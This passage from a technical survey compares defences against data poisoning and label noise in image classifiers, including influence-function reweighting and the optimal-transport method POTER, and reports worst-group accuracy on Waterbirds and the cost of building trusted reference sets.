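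Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest using a base set with enough examples from every group and no poisons. They did not test this, but later experiments with wrong labels give some evidence for it. Such errors resemble the subpopulation attack because a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" is the same kind of training example whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use a trusted set with group labels to decide how much weight other examples should have. They train a network on about 90% of the training set and use the rest to retrain its last layer. For each example i in this remaining part, they calculate how a small increase in its weight would change the loss on a trusted group g:

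change in loss on g = −∇L_gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇L_g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted group, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. If the result is negative, the example helps the group, so the method increases its weight. The method focuses most on groups with high losses, then retrains the last layer and repeats the calculation.

Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data used for retraining, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, while most of the correctly labelled ones received higher weights than examples from the large groups. The method therefore distinguished mislabelled examples from rare legitimate ones, which Just Train Twice and EPIc had failed to do. However, only the retraining labels were flipped, and a real attacker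 could also poison the 90% of the data from which the network had learned its features.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels throughout the training set. Their method, POTER, compares the training images in each class with trusted reference images of the same class. It calculates the cheapest way to match the two sets, where a match costs more if the images have different features and each reference image can take only a fixed share of the matches. The solution gives every training image a value fᵢ, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Its weight is

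wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−fⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all training images j, and τ controls how much the weights differ. A typical waterbird on water has a high fᵢ and a low weight, because the training set contains far more such images than the reference set. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" also has a low weight, because it looks unlike the trusted waterbirds. The fixed shares are important. When the researchers weighted images simply by their distance from the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER.

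The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after random label flips. Jo and colleagues took the figures for Just Train Twice from an earlier paper.

| Method | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

At 30% label noise, the training images labelled "waterbird" include about 1,100 landbirds and 780 real waterbirds. Group DRO's decline shows that group labels for the training set are not enough if the class labels are unreliable.

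The reference set can be small and can contain some errors. In the test without flipped labels, POTER normally used 599 images from the two minority groups, but it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% with only about 60 of them. It still reached 82.5% when the researchers flipped 30% of the reference labels.

Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker, and deliberate errors are harder to handle than random ones. The poisons in gradient matching, for instance, are slightly altered, correctly labelled images of waterbirds on land. A method that favours examples similar to trusted images of waterbirds on land would probably give these poisons high weights. An attacker who knew the trusted images could also design poisons to resemble them.

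Even a small trusted set can take a lot of work to collect. To find 50 waterbirds on land by checking random images, someone would have to look through about 4,300 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set. Finding 50 blond men in CelebA would mean checking about 5,900 images. Searching by label and background would be quicker, but almost half the images it returned from the poisoned Waterbirds data would be poisons. Someone would still have to look at each bird, and looking would not reveal the subtle changes made by gradient matching. Trusted examples from a separate, secure source would avoid this problem.

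Defences can also reduce accuracy. Qiao and colleagues report that their method lowers average accuracy. They also had to split their group-labelled data in half, because using the same images to set the weights and to choose the best model led to overfitting. *TARE* (2026) studied the accuracy lost through fine-pruning, a defence that repairs a trained network using clean data. The loss varied by four points depending only on how much clean data the defender had, and it fell to zero as the amount increased.

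Building a balanced trusted set also requires knowing which groups exist. POTER reached 89.3% on Waterbirds without any group labels, but it used the benchmark's whole validation set as its reference set, and that set is already balanced by background. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the reference set. Legitimate examples from that group might receive as little weight as poisons.
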